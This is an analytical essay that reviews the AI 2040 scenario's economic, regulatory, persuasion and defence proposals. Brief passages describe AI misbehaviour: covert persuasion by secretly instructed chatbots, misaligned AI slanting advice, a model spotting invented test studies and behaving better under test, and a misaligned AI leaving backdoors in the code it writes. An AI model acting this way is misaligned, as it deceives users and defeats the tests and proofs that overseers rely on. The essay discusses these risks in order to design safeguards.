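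Trammell and Korinek, who review economists' models of advanced AI, describe this as capital that can "self-replicate". If AI also speeds up research, capital can "self-improve" and growth is faster still. But self-replication doesn't guarantee a huge acceleration. Coefficient Giving's *Catchup Growth Technical Note* explains that the size of the effect also depends on how much people invest, how quickly machines wear out, and whether land, energy or materials run short. (Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder.)

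### Checking Plan A's figures

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review of the scenario, reports that American growth in the model reaches a bit over 80 per cent a year in 2033 and stays there through 2039, which multiplies output about 60-fold in seven years. The reviewer guesses 30 to 60 per cent, which would multiply output by between 6 and 27 over the same period.

The scenario reaches this growth even though the United States is limited to 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Companies want far more, so a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. Governments auction the permits and use the proceeds to fund the citizen's dividend, as *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* explains.

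These figures are consistent if owners pay for a permit for every robot every year. Eighty million permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, or about $46,000 for each of 345 million Americans, close to the $45,000 the reviewer gives for the 2032 dividend. Compute permits could then add very little to the dividend, which seems odd when compute is also scarce.

The later dividends are harder to reconcile with the growth rates. American output was about $30 trillion in 2025. If it grows by 3 per cent a year until 2031, by half in 2032 and by 80 per cent a year after that, it will be about $315 trillion in 2035. Scott Alexander's figure for that year's dividend, $1.6 million a person, adds up to $550 trillion. *How We Get Through the Singularity Without Losing Control*, a Buying Into the Singularity podcast with Larsen and Romeo Dean, mentions a dividend of $10 million a person by 2040.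 That would take nearly 60 per cent of that year's output, which is at least possible. Inflation or faster growth before 2032 might explain the mismatch in 2035, but a better model should make such totals agree.

It should also settle how fast the cap rises. The reviewer quotes a limit of fourfold growth a year in the production of robots and compute, but Rodriguez and Cox describe one doubling a year. If the number of American robots grew at these rates from the 80 million in 2032, it would reach 20 billion by 2040 with one doubling a year, and 5 trillion with fourfold growth. The higher figure is about 15,000 robots for every American, so the fourfold rule can't last long.

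The employment figure needs an explanation too. People might lose their jobs because machines are cheaper, or quit because the dividend pays more than their wages. Retraining could help some of the people who lost their jobs, but not those who chose to quit.

### Why most economists expect less

Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a large survey of economists and AI experts, who expect major progress in AI but growth rates close to today's. If AI progress is extremely rapid by 2030, they expect growth of 3.5 per cent a year by 2050, with 55 per cent of adults working or looking for work, compared with about 62 per cent now.

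Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) gives an even lower estimate, in which AI makes the economy 1.5 per cent larger by 2035 and 3.7 per cent larger by 2075. Growth returns to its old trend once companies have finished adopting AI. Penn Wharton warns that the estimate relies on limited data about AI's early effects. Wachter and Wachter are unusual in putting expected long-term growth at about 7 per cent, with a lot of uncertainty.

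Damon Binder, a physicist by training, works at Coefficient Giving and wrote the series on robots that Larsen calls the best analysis he knows. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) complains that economists usually avoid the question by denying that AI will be able to do what people do. This is a fair criticism of forecasts that extrapolate from the AI of 2023, but less so of the survey, whose respondents accepted rapid progress and still forecast growth of 3.5 per cent. They may have doubted that capable AI would lead to the automation of nearly all physical work, which Binder's argument requires.

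The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives the economists' reasons, which include slow adoption, ageing populations, geopolitical trouble and human bottlenecks, which are tasks that machines can't do but other work depends on. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move into those tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that people can switch to those tasks. A redundant lorry driver can't quickly become a surgeon, although AI might help with the training.

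Bottlenecks also affect measured GDP growth, because statisticians weight each industry's growth by its share of spending. Suppose robots double the output of goods that make up 20 per cent of spending, while everything else grows by 2 per cent. GDP then grows by about 22 per cent. If those goods become so cheap that they fall to 5 per cent of spending, GDP grows by only about 7 per cent when their output doubles again. Economists call the rising relative price of what slow-growing industries produce "cost disease". For GDP to grow by 85 per cent, the industries that double their output would have to make up about 85 per cent of spending. That could happen if AI took over most services, or if companies spent most of the economy's output on new factories.

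Binder avoids this by forecasting physical output without converting it into GDP. That is sensible, since military power and material comfort depend on how much an economy builds. But Plan A's 85 per cent figure is for GDP, so Binder's results support it only indirectly.

Economists who expect slow adoption think companies may need decades to reorganise around AI. Binder answers that delays would postpone explosive growth without preventing it, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is a good answer to people who think explosive growth will never happen, but it doesn't help Plan A, whose permits and dividends assume that growth takes off by 2033.

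Past forecasts are a reason for caution. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compares the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions of accelerating growth with American GDP, and finds that the few strong years came from a housing boom and the recovery from COVID-19. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model linking investment in compute to automation and growth, would be a natural starting point for improving Plan A's model. But Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* notes that GATE's default run has the world economy growing by 23 per cent in 2027, which looks far too early with that year a month away.

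### How fast robots could build robots

The robot doubling time is how long it takes the world to double its number of robots. The latest doubling took six years, according to *The Industrial Explosion*, published by Forethought. People still design, build and install almost everything that goes into a robot, and Binder asks how fast the number of robots could grow if people didn't have to.

His method, which he explains in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, starts with American government records of what 398 industries buy from one another. Making a robot takes motors, motors take copper, and copper takes mining machines and electricity. Binder adds the equipment that each industry needs and how quickly it wears out, then replaces every worker with machines. The fastest rate g at which all the industries can grow together satisfies

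x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists each industry's output. Ax is the part of output that industries use up as materials, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment that growth requires. Nothing is left for people to consume, so the result is an upper limit for today's production methods.

Robots are a small part of the cost. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000 when produced at car-industry volumes. If it replaces labour worth $30 an hour and works around the clock, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The cost of the computing that controls it is much less certain. Binder takes a central estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain from a range spanning a factor of 10,000. If robots and compute were both ten times more expensive, the doubling time would still be just over two years, even at today's factory hours. Binder accepts that compute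 costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth a lot, but expects those costs to fall quickly.

Materials limit growth less than one might expect, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Oil is the exception, because building enough equipment for an economy four times larger would nearly use it up, and an economy that switched to solar or nuclear power would grow more slowly. Construction delays slow growth more than mining does, because a half-built factory produces nothing. Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings.

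The table shows how many robots there would be at several doubling times, starting from a million. If the number doubles every year, it grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, in ten years, to about a billion.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | A million robots after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | The latest doubling of the world's robots | 3 million |
| 2.2 years | Binder, with some output going to consumers | 23 million |
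| 1.2 years | Binder, with all output reinvested | 320 million |
| 1 year | Forethought's estimate for automated factories | 1 billion |
| 9 months | Binder, with every factory running every hour of the week | 10 billion |

These rates describe an economy that already consists mostly of mines, power stations and machine factories. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder estimates how long today's American economy would take to reach that state. Machinery and metal production would double within months. Under the most plausible assumptions, energy production would take about four or five years to double, but only about two more years to double again. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth.

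Plan A seems to move faster than Binder's model. If robots double about once a year after passing 20 million, the model reaches 80 million roughly six years after full automation. Plan A has 80 million American robots in 2032, three years before its AIs match top human experts in every field. It also has output growing by 80 per cent a year at a point when, in Binder's model, it would still be hard to double energy production in four years.

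Plan A could answer that growth need not wait for robots. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that an earlier stage, in which AIs direct human workers, could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. The tenfold figure comes from multiplying rough guesses: workers become twice as productive, organisations run three times better, and twice as many people do manual work. If that is how the scenario gets its early growth, though, employment in factories and on building sites should rise before it collapses. Binder also thinks that more people might work in factories during the boom. To be useful to Larsen, a model would have to show when this stage ends.

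Some of Binder's readers think advanced chips will be the bottleneck, because chip factories are complex and take years to build. Binder replies that chips are a small fraction of the equipment an automated economy needs, but concedes that his broad industry categories might hide the problem. Another reader asks who would buy everything, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At one doubling a year, the economy would reach that level in under three and a half years. After that, continued growth would depend on new kinds of consumption, or on governments and companies trying to build more than their rivals.

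In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. Someone who shared the interview commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That seems right, and Larsen's request for doubling times for realistic versions of Plans A to D follows from it. He suggests adding factories and robots to the AI Futures Model.

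### Capping compute, and the trouble with robots

Plan A would control this growth through cap and trade, a method governments already use to limit pollution. A government sets a national limit, sells permits up to that limit, and lets companies trade them. The companies that can earn the most from permits will usually buy them, so officials control the total without choosing which companies get permits.

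Compute suits this method because engineers rate chips in FLOP per second, the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform each second, so the same permit can cover one H100 or part of a newer chip. Inspectors also know where to look because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, the companies and factories that make AI chips are all in the United States, China or countries that depend closely on them.

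Someone still has to decide which chips to regulate. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that Plan A would leave consumer devices alone unless their production seemed likely to roughly double. Governments could then cap consumer chips too, or have manufacturers redesign them so that nobody can train AI on them.

A cap also rewards anyone who gets more out of each chip. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want a permit market partly for this reason, since efficient AI would use less energy and let universities and small companies compete. This is a drawback for Plan A because the Consortium is trying to hold back more efficient algorithms, and expensive permits would make those algorithms more profitable.

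Computing power can be measured in FLOP per second, but no single unit measures how much a welding arm, a self-driving excavator and a laundry-folding machine each add to the economy. The simplest rule would be one permit per robot, but a robot vacuum cleaner would then need the same permit as an excavator. And if the permit costs $200,000 and the robot's body costs $30,000, manufacturers will make each robot as fast and strong as they can, perhaps with a dozen arms.

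Charging by mass would solve the vacuum cleaner problem, and inspectors could check mass with a weighbridge. But it would charge almost nothing for small drones, which is a flaw in a treaty between military rivals. Charging by power has a similar flaw, because a better motor does more work with the same electricity. Binder's robots draw about one kilowatt each, so 80 million of them would use 80 gigawatts, roughly a sixth of America's average electricity consumption.

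A cap on replacement value, the cost of building the robot again, would treat large and small robots more evenly, but it would loosen as robots got cheaper. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs have recently fallen by 40 per cent a year. At that rate, a fixed dollar limit would allow about 13 times as many robots after five years. Regulators could correct for falling prices, but they would need to know how much of each fall came from cheaper production and how much from worse robots.

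The most relevant unit would be the human labour that a robot can replace. A robot that works all 8,760 hours of the year at a human pace does the work of about four people who each work 2,000 hours. Regulators could test each robot model on a standard set of tasks, but a robot's abilities depend on its software, which its owner could upgrade the day after the test.

The general compute cap is far too loose for governments to control robots through the chips that run them. On Binder's central estimate, 80 million robots would need the equivalent of about 21 million H100 chips, less than half a per cent of the 5 billion that the United States may have in 2032. Governments would need a separate, much smaller cap on chips for controlling robots, and some way to stop owners from running robots on other chips.

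Larsen would also accept a policy that limits growth without capping robots. One promising option is to cap electricity. Plan A already confines AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, so inspectors could meter the power entering each zone, and satellites could spot most new power stations inside it. Binder thinks energy is probably the best single measure of an automated economy's size. Companies would still find ways to use less power, but physics limits how much they can save when melting steel or moving earth. The cap would have to be tight, because a rule that let energy double every year would have no effect if doubling takes four years anyway.

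Dividing the permits between countries may be harder than choosing the unit. The reviewer who discusses the robot cap in *Plan A by AI 2040* sees no obvious compromise between American and Chinese interests. Equal permits per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on the number each country already has. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main deal and negotiating a cap a year or two later. This seems reasonable because robots add little to the danger of a broken deal until there are enough of them to rebuild chip factories quickly. But the reviewer expects AI to disrupt the labour market by about 2031, so a cap introduced in 2032 might be too late to protect jobs.

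### What AI companies would be worth

Larsen's last economic request is for a model of the AI industry under Plans A, S and D that covers company valuations, profit margins and the number of companies at the frontier. A simple version needs only one equation:

profit per company = industry revenue × profit margin / number of companies

Plan A would push margins down. Total research transparency would end the advantage that leading companies get from secret algorithms, and the AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies to catch up. Kokotajlo tells Luisa Rodriguez, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, that AI would be "commoditised", with many equivalent products competing for customers. Under Plan D, a few companies keep their methods secret and race ahead. The effect of Plan S is harder to predict. If a halt applied only at the frontier, weaker companies could catch up and compete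 on price. If it stopped all AI research, the leaders would keep their advantage while the halt lasted.

The table uses made-up numbers to show how much this could matter.

| | Plan A | Plan S | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies at the frontier | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Profit margin | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Yearly profit per company, if industry revenue is $1 trillion | $3.3 billion | $20 billion | $133 billion |

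With these numbers, the industry would have to be 40 times larger under Plan A for a leading company to earn as much as under Plan D. If AI revenue grew as fast as the scenario's economy, reaching that size would take a little over six years. Revenue would probably grow under Plan D too, perhaps faster, but shareholders would also have to weigh the chance that a misaligned AI takes over and their shares become worthless. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) offers a way to estimate revenue. It compares growth in two worlds, one that restricts AI to tools that assist people and one that allows autonomous agents. A similar comparison could separate Plan S from the other plans.

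How the government distributes permits could matter as much as competition. When it auctions them, most of the profit from scarce robots and chips goes to the public. If it gave them to existing companies for free, as governments have sometimes done with pollution permits, each robot permit would be a gift worth $200,000. Companies that opposed an auction might welcome the same cap with free permits, so a model of the industry should include both auctioned and free permits.

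Investors might also value the same profits less. Wachter and Wachter estimate that uncertainty about AI raises the extra return investors demand from shares by about 3 percentage points, and the return on safe assets by about half a point. A combined rise from 7 to 10.5 per cent in the required return would cut the value of a company with steady profits by a third. Faster profit growth could outweigh this, but under Plan A much of that growth may go to companies that use cheap AI instead of those that make it. The podcast with Larsen and Dean discusses why investors who expect something like Plan A might do worse with AI stocks than with a broad index.

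A fall in AI shares would affect many people who never chose to invest in AI. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, Nvidia makes up about 8.5 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the seven biggest technology companies together about 37 per cent. If a deal halved the value of those seven and left everything else unchanged, the index would fall by more than 18 per cent. Some of the seven, such as Apple and Tesla, earn most of their money from products other than AI, so the real effect might be smaller, and a president would want an estimate of it before announcing a deal.

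## Limiting persuasion by AI and improving public reasoning

Plan A would limit how persuasive companies may make their AIs, but it gives no standard that a regulator could apply. In his list for the AI Futures Project, Larsen calls such a standard extremely important for preserving human autonomy. It would have to separate "helping someone learn new things" from "convincing them that you are right", which is difficult because the same facts, presented in the same order, can do either.

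Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts building relationships, capturing attention and inventing ideologies as persuasion, as well as argument. The best experiments cover only written conversations, and a regulator would probably start with those too.

### One open conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

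The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AIs moved it 4.6 points further. The debaters then spent eight hours with a tool for studying the AI that had beaten them, but they were still 4.1 points behind.

Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm finished 5.9 points behind the AIs. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence a person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

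The AIs seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

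A regulator could therefore weaken persuasion by limiting the length and speed of AI replies. But the limit would also make AI worse at teaching. People who talked to the slower AI rated both their own learning and its arguments about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

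### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All these people had agreed to discuss a political question for money. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks, then divided them into three groups for another eight weeks.

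One group kept the ordinary chatbot. Another got a version secretly instructed to argue against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The third used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The hidden campaign moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect from the hidden campaign, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

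The hidden campaign had few chances to work. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Its remarks had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open campaign. Repetition didn't seem to help. Users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more than the others' did.

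The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If the 21 points faded as quickly as in the British experiments, about 3 would remain after ten months. A hidden campaign could also continue for years. Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and did not specially train it to persuade, so their result is good evidence about a company that quietly edits a chatbot's instructions but much weaker evidence about one that trains a model to persuade.

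### Three conversations and five standards

Any standard has to work on ordinary conversations such as these:

- **The vaccine question.** A parent asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism. The chatbot explains that large studies have found no link, and the parent changes their mind.
- **The requested speech.** A student asks for the strongest possible case for a basic income, gets one that contains only true statements, and ends up supporting the policy.
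- **The hidden aside.** Someone asks for help with a household budget. On secret instructions from the company, the chatbot helps, then adds a true remark about how a basic income has helped people like the user.

Most people would presumably want a rule that allows the first two and bans the third.

| Standard | Vaccine question | Requested speech | Hidden aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: no attempt to change the user's opinion | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
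| Deception: no false or misleading statements | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless hiding the instructions counts |
| One-sidedness: both sides must appear | Banned | Banned | Banned, unless it mentions a drawback |
| Measured change: no large average shift in opinion | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Consent: the user must have asked for it | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |

An intent standard needs an exception for users who ask for an argument. It works best when a company has written down its aim, as in the hidden aside. But a model can become persuasive without anyone intending it, because training that rewards answers people like may reward convincing ones. A misaligned AI with its own reasons to persuade also wouldn't leave written instructions for an inspector to find.

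A deception standard is worth having because listeners are bad at noticing false claims. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro Human AI Declaration* includes a simple one that requires an AI to identify itself as artificial and forbids it to pose as a professional. But the hidden aside would comply with both rules. An AI that can produce 37 claims in one conversation can also mislead by choosing which true claims to include.

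Requiring the chatbot to present both sides would force it to give the parent bad arguments about vaccines. A chatbot could also easily meet the requirement without being fair. When the chatbot in the American experiment argued against a basic income, it often acknowledged the policy's benefits first, so a crude test would have counted its remarks as balanced.

Judging persuasion by how much it changes opinions gives the wrong result in all three conversations. It would penalize the vaccine answer for being persuasive and allow the hidden aside because its effect is tiny. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and Brown, 2024) distinguishes between harm from the outcome of persuasion and harm from the process, and argues that existing safeguards concentrate on outcomes. A limit on opinion change has this problem, because it would allow a trick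 that changes someone's opinion only slightly.

The same measurement could apply to a whole model instead of a single conversation. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* calls for a ban on models with superhuman persuasion. If "superhuman" means better than expert humans in a written conversation, the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested already meet that definition, and the ban would cover much of the industry.

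Consent is the only one of the five standards that sorts these conversations correctly, but it fails in a slightly different case. Suppose the user asks directly whether the country should introduce a basic income, and the company has secretly slanted the chatbot's answer. The user asked for advice, so the answer meets the consent standard despite the slant. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts that the main danger will take this form. People will usually have good reason to trust an AI's advice, and may not notice when it is occasionally wrong.

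A consent rule therefore needs a second part requiring companies to disclose any instruction or training meant to favour a particular view. To detect slants that nobody intended, a regulator could test whether a model's advice follows the evidence. Testers would invent a policy and write two sets of studies about it, one favourable and one unfavourable. A model that helps people learn should recommend the policy when given the first set and advise against it when given the second. A slanted model would give much the same advice both times.

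This test comes fairly close to drawing the distinction Larsen wants, at least for questions of fact, but it can't settle how much a voter should value equality over growth. A capable model might also recognise invented studies and behave better during the test. Still, the test would give companies something to measure before 2033, when companies in the scenario come under pressure to train "truthseeking AIs", according to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*. The reviewer questions how effective that training would be.

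### Catching hidden influence

A rule that covered only hidden influence would miss open persuasion, which is stronger. On the three-question scale, an open conversation with one user in ten would shift average opinion about as much as the hidden campaign did by targeting everyone. However, people can refuse an open conversation or seek out the other side. Hidden influence could still matter, since a company that used it on 100 million voters could change a million votes if the 1-point estimate is right.

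Regulators would struggle to detect such an effect by surveying users. Even with 2,566 people in the final comparison, the plausible range for the hidden campaign's effect ran from 1.6 points away from its goal to 3.7 points toward it. Checking what the chatbot writes would be much easier. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors regularly send a chatbot the same prompts and check whether its answers become more political.

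If a chatbot inserts its message into 3.4 per cent of conversations, auditors have about a 97 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in 100 test conversations. Auditors who asked about jobs and money would probably find it sooner. They would still need to compare the answers with those of an unmodified model, since a basic income may be relevant to the conversation.

Users also provide some protection. Those given the secretly modified chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they used it about as much during the experiment. A company that made its chatbot argue harder would have more influence but would also be easier to catch.

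A company could hide persuasion from auditors by targeting only certain users, such as undecided voters in one state. Auditors would then need test accounts with realistic histories, or conversations that real users agree to share. The alternative is to monitor everyone, which Plan A might make possible. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that Plan A reserves only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer services that never store conversations. Another 100 million would have a partial guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none.

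A government that searched those conversations for illegal persuasion would also learn what its citizens think about politics. In reply to the critique, one of Plan A's authors said the plan would still work with a much larger private share. A persuasion rule enforced with test accounts would fit that version, because nobody would have to read users' conversations.

### Tools for better judgement

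Larsen also wants research on AI that improves public reasoning, and invites people to work on any of the proposals in a supplement called "AI for Epistemics". Epistemics here means how people form beliefs and judge evidence. The AI Futures Project lists the supplement under "Speculative Analysis".

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* describes two kinds of work. One is to make AIs better at judgement, for instance by having them write and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions as training data. The other is to get good advice to the people who need it. Forethought especially wants to impress AI companies and governments early, since they will have the best models and make the most important decisions. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) lists two more favourite projects: an organisation that uses AI to investigate important questions, and laws against harmful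 persuasion.

Forecasting has advanced furthest. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. A team of top human forecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

The next challenge Alexander names is the conditional forecast, which estimates how one event would change the chance of another. Governments considering Plan A would need many of these, such as how likely a secret AI project is if they sign the deal and if they don't. Only one of those futures will happen, so nobody can check the other half of the forecast. Researchers could start with decisions that many cities or states face separately, where some choose each option and the results are available within a year or two.

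### Whether anyone would use them

One reader of Larsen's post objects that most of these tools don't need to be invented. The reader says some already exist and only need more users, such as a website where AI reviews a draft for mistakes. Others need lobbying, such as getting news organisations to include AI fact-checks. The reader considers tests of whether AIs reason honestly part of alignment research, which leaves lie detectors for humans as the only hard technical problem on the reader's list. The reader also doubts that better arguments would reach everyone, since 28 per cent of American adults had very low literacy in a 2023 survey.

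The objection is mostly right about where the difficulty will eventually lie. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* expects that as AI automates research, anyone willing to use enough compute will be able to build strong tools quickly, and that building them will eventually stop being the hard part. But the objection understates how much work remains now. Conditional forecasting is unsolved, and a fact-checker would have to be fast and very reliable to keep up with 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation.

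A commenter on *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly* treats good public reasoning as roughly the product of how much people want to understand and how well they can. If that is right, a better tool helps a lot when somebody wants to check a claim but doesn't have time to trace its source, though it does nothing for somebody who doesn't want to use it.

People may also reject a tool once it contradicts them. *What's important in AI for epistemics* therefore favours early adoption, before anyone knows which side the results will help. Two governments could agree on a forecasting system and test it on settled questions before using it on questions about the deal. Political parties could do the same with a fact-checker well before an election.

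A fact-checker that half the country trusts would be an excellent way to influence people covertly. It should therefore have to pass the strictest persuasion tests, including the one with invented evidence, before schools or broadcasters rely on it.

Researchers could test the adoption objection on a platform like the one Velez and colleagues built. They could give half the users a button that checks any claim against its original source, then count how many press it over eight weeks without being prompted or paid. At the end, both groups would answer factual questions about subjects they had discussed. If few people used the button but those who did learned a lot, funding should go toward getting more people to use such tools. If many used it and learned nothing, the tools themselves need more work.

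## Spending on defence and limiting AI weapons

Tools for better public reasoning would take up a tiny part of the defence budget that Plan A makes possible. In his list for the AI Futures Project, Larsen asks for someone to work out a $100 trillion defence plan for the mid-2030s, covering biological attacks, cyberattacks, persuasion and other threats. He also asks whether the United States and China should agree to limit AI superweapons, weapons powerful enough to overturn the military balance. The answers depend on each other, because a country that cheats by secretly building such a weapon gains less from it when everyone else has good defences.

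### Speeding up defence

Larsen calls the spending programme the "ambitious D/acc plan". D/acc is short for defensive acceleration, an idea from Vitalik Buterin's essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). Buterin proposed speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to harm them, such as cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics and more secure software. He also wanted defences that work without a powerful central authority, which rules out mass surveillance.

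The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* proposes strengthening the use of AI in cyber defence while delaying or limiting broad access to capabilities that help attackers. Plan A may need such limits more than rival plans do, because it deliberately spreads capable AI widely.

Spending more on the same military programmes probably wouldn't be enough. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the United States designed its current defence programme before capable AI existed, and that it can't protect the country from AI-enabled threats by itself.

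### Where $100 trillion would come from

In *The President's $1.5 Trillion Pentagon Budget Will Not Make the Country Safer*, the Center for American Progress puts the latest request to Congress at $1.45 trillion for the Pentagon and about $50 billion for other defence. Larsen's sum is 67 times that total, and more than three times what the American economy produced in 2025.

Larsen doesn't say how many years the money covers or which countries would pay. The scenario's growth rates imply American output of about $315 trillion in 2035. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. At a steady growth rate, world output would reach about $1,800 trillion by the middle of the decade. If the world grew as fast as the United States does in the scenario, the figure would be about $1,200 trillion.

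| Who spends the $100 trillion, and when | Share of their output |
|---|---|
| The United States, all in 2035 | 32% |
| The United States, from 2034 to 2036 | 10% |
| The whole world, all in 2035 | 5 to 8% |

The United States spent about a tenth of its output on defence in the late 1950s and about 40 per cent at the height of the Second World War, so all three versions have rough precedents. But the scenario also includes a dividend, which Hamamoto puts at about $1 million per American adult in 2035, or some $270 trillion in total. The country couldn't pay that and spend $100 trillion on defence in the same year, because together they exceed its output.

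The plan also depends on explosive growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider 4 to 5 per cent a year a more reasonable baseline. At that rate, $100 trillion would be more than twice America's annual output in 2035.

In the scenario, a government could build less than its defence budget suggests, because Plan A caps the number of robots and chips. Past some point, a larger budget would only raise the price of permits.

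### Securing software

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was substantially better at exploiting flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice.

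The defenders' head start was short, because on 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Under Plan A, the Consortium controls how fast AI capabilities rise, so it could give defenders each new level of hacking ability a year before anyone else. That would cost little money, but companies would have to wait for their newest products.

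A formal proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, which can't be done by finding and fixing them one at a time. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such proofs used to take years of expert work. For example, those for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

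At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, seL4's proofs would cost $5 million, and 1 per cent of Larsen's budget would pay for 200,000 projects of that size. There have never been enough specialists for anywhere near that many projects, whatever the budget. AI supplies the labour, so the money could go to compute.

A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. One of the 123 results shows only that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. A proof about a library also can't stop an employee from giving a password to a caller. People still have to decide what each program should and shouldn't do, which is slow work for old systems that nobody fully understands.

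Installing the repairs may take even longer. Hospitals and power companies test updates before using them, because a bad update can shut them down. The Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that organisations are racing to patch flaws that AI has found, and that the US director of national intelligence blamed this patching for an outage at the National Security Agency. More money would help with test systems and replacement equipment, but organisations would still have to schedule downtime.

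A further problem for Plan A is that the AIs rewriting the world's software would be the same ones it keeps under guard, and a misaligned AI could leave a backdoor. Machine-checked proofs are especially useful here because a small, well-understood program checks every step, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. They would only need to read the statement it proved and make sure it covered what they cared about.

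### Defending against epidemics

According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of their interview, Kokotajlo thinks misuse of AI by small groups is mostly manageable, except for biological weapons, where attackers may have the advantage over defenders. Much of the equipment for defence already exists and is cheap compared with $100 trillion.

- **Detection.** Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage and in samples from travellers. If infections double every three days, finding an outbreak 15 days earlier means finding it when 32 times fewer people have caught the disease.
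- **Protective equipment.** A reusable respirator costs roughly $30, so one for each of the world's 8.3 billion people would cost about $250 billion.
- **Air filtration.** A $200 air purifier for each person would cost about $1.7 trillion. If each drew 50 watts, running them all at once would take about 415 gigawatts, or an eighth of the world's average electricity use.

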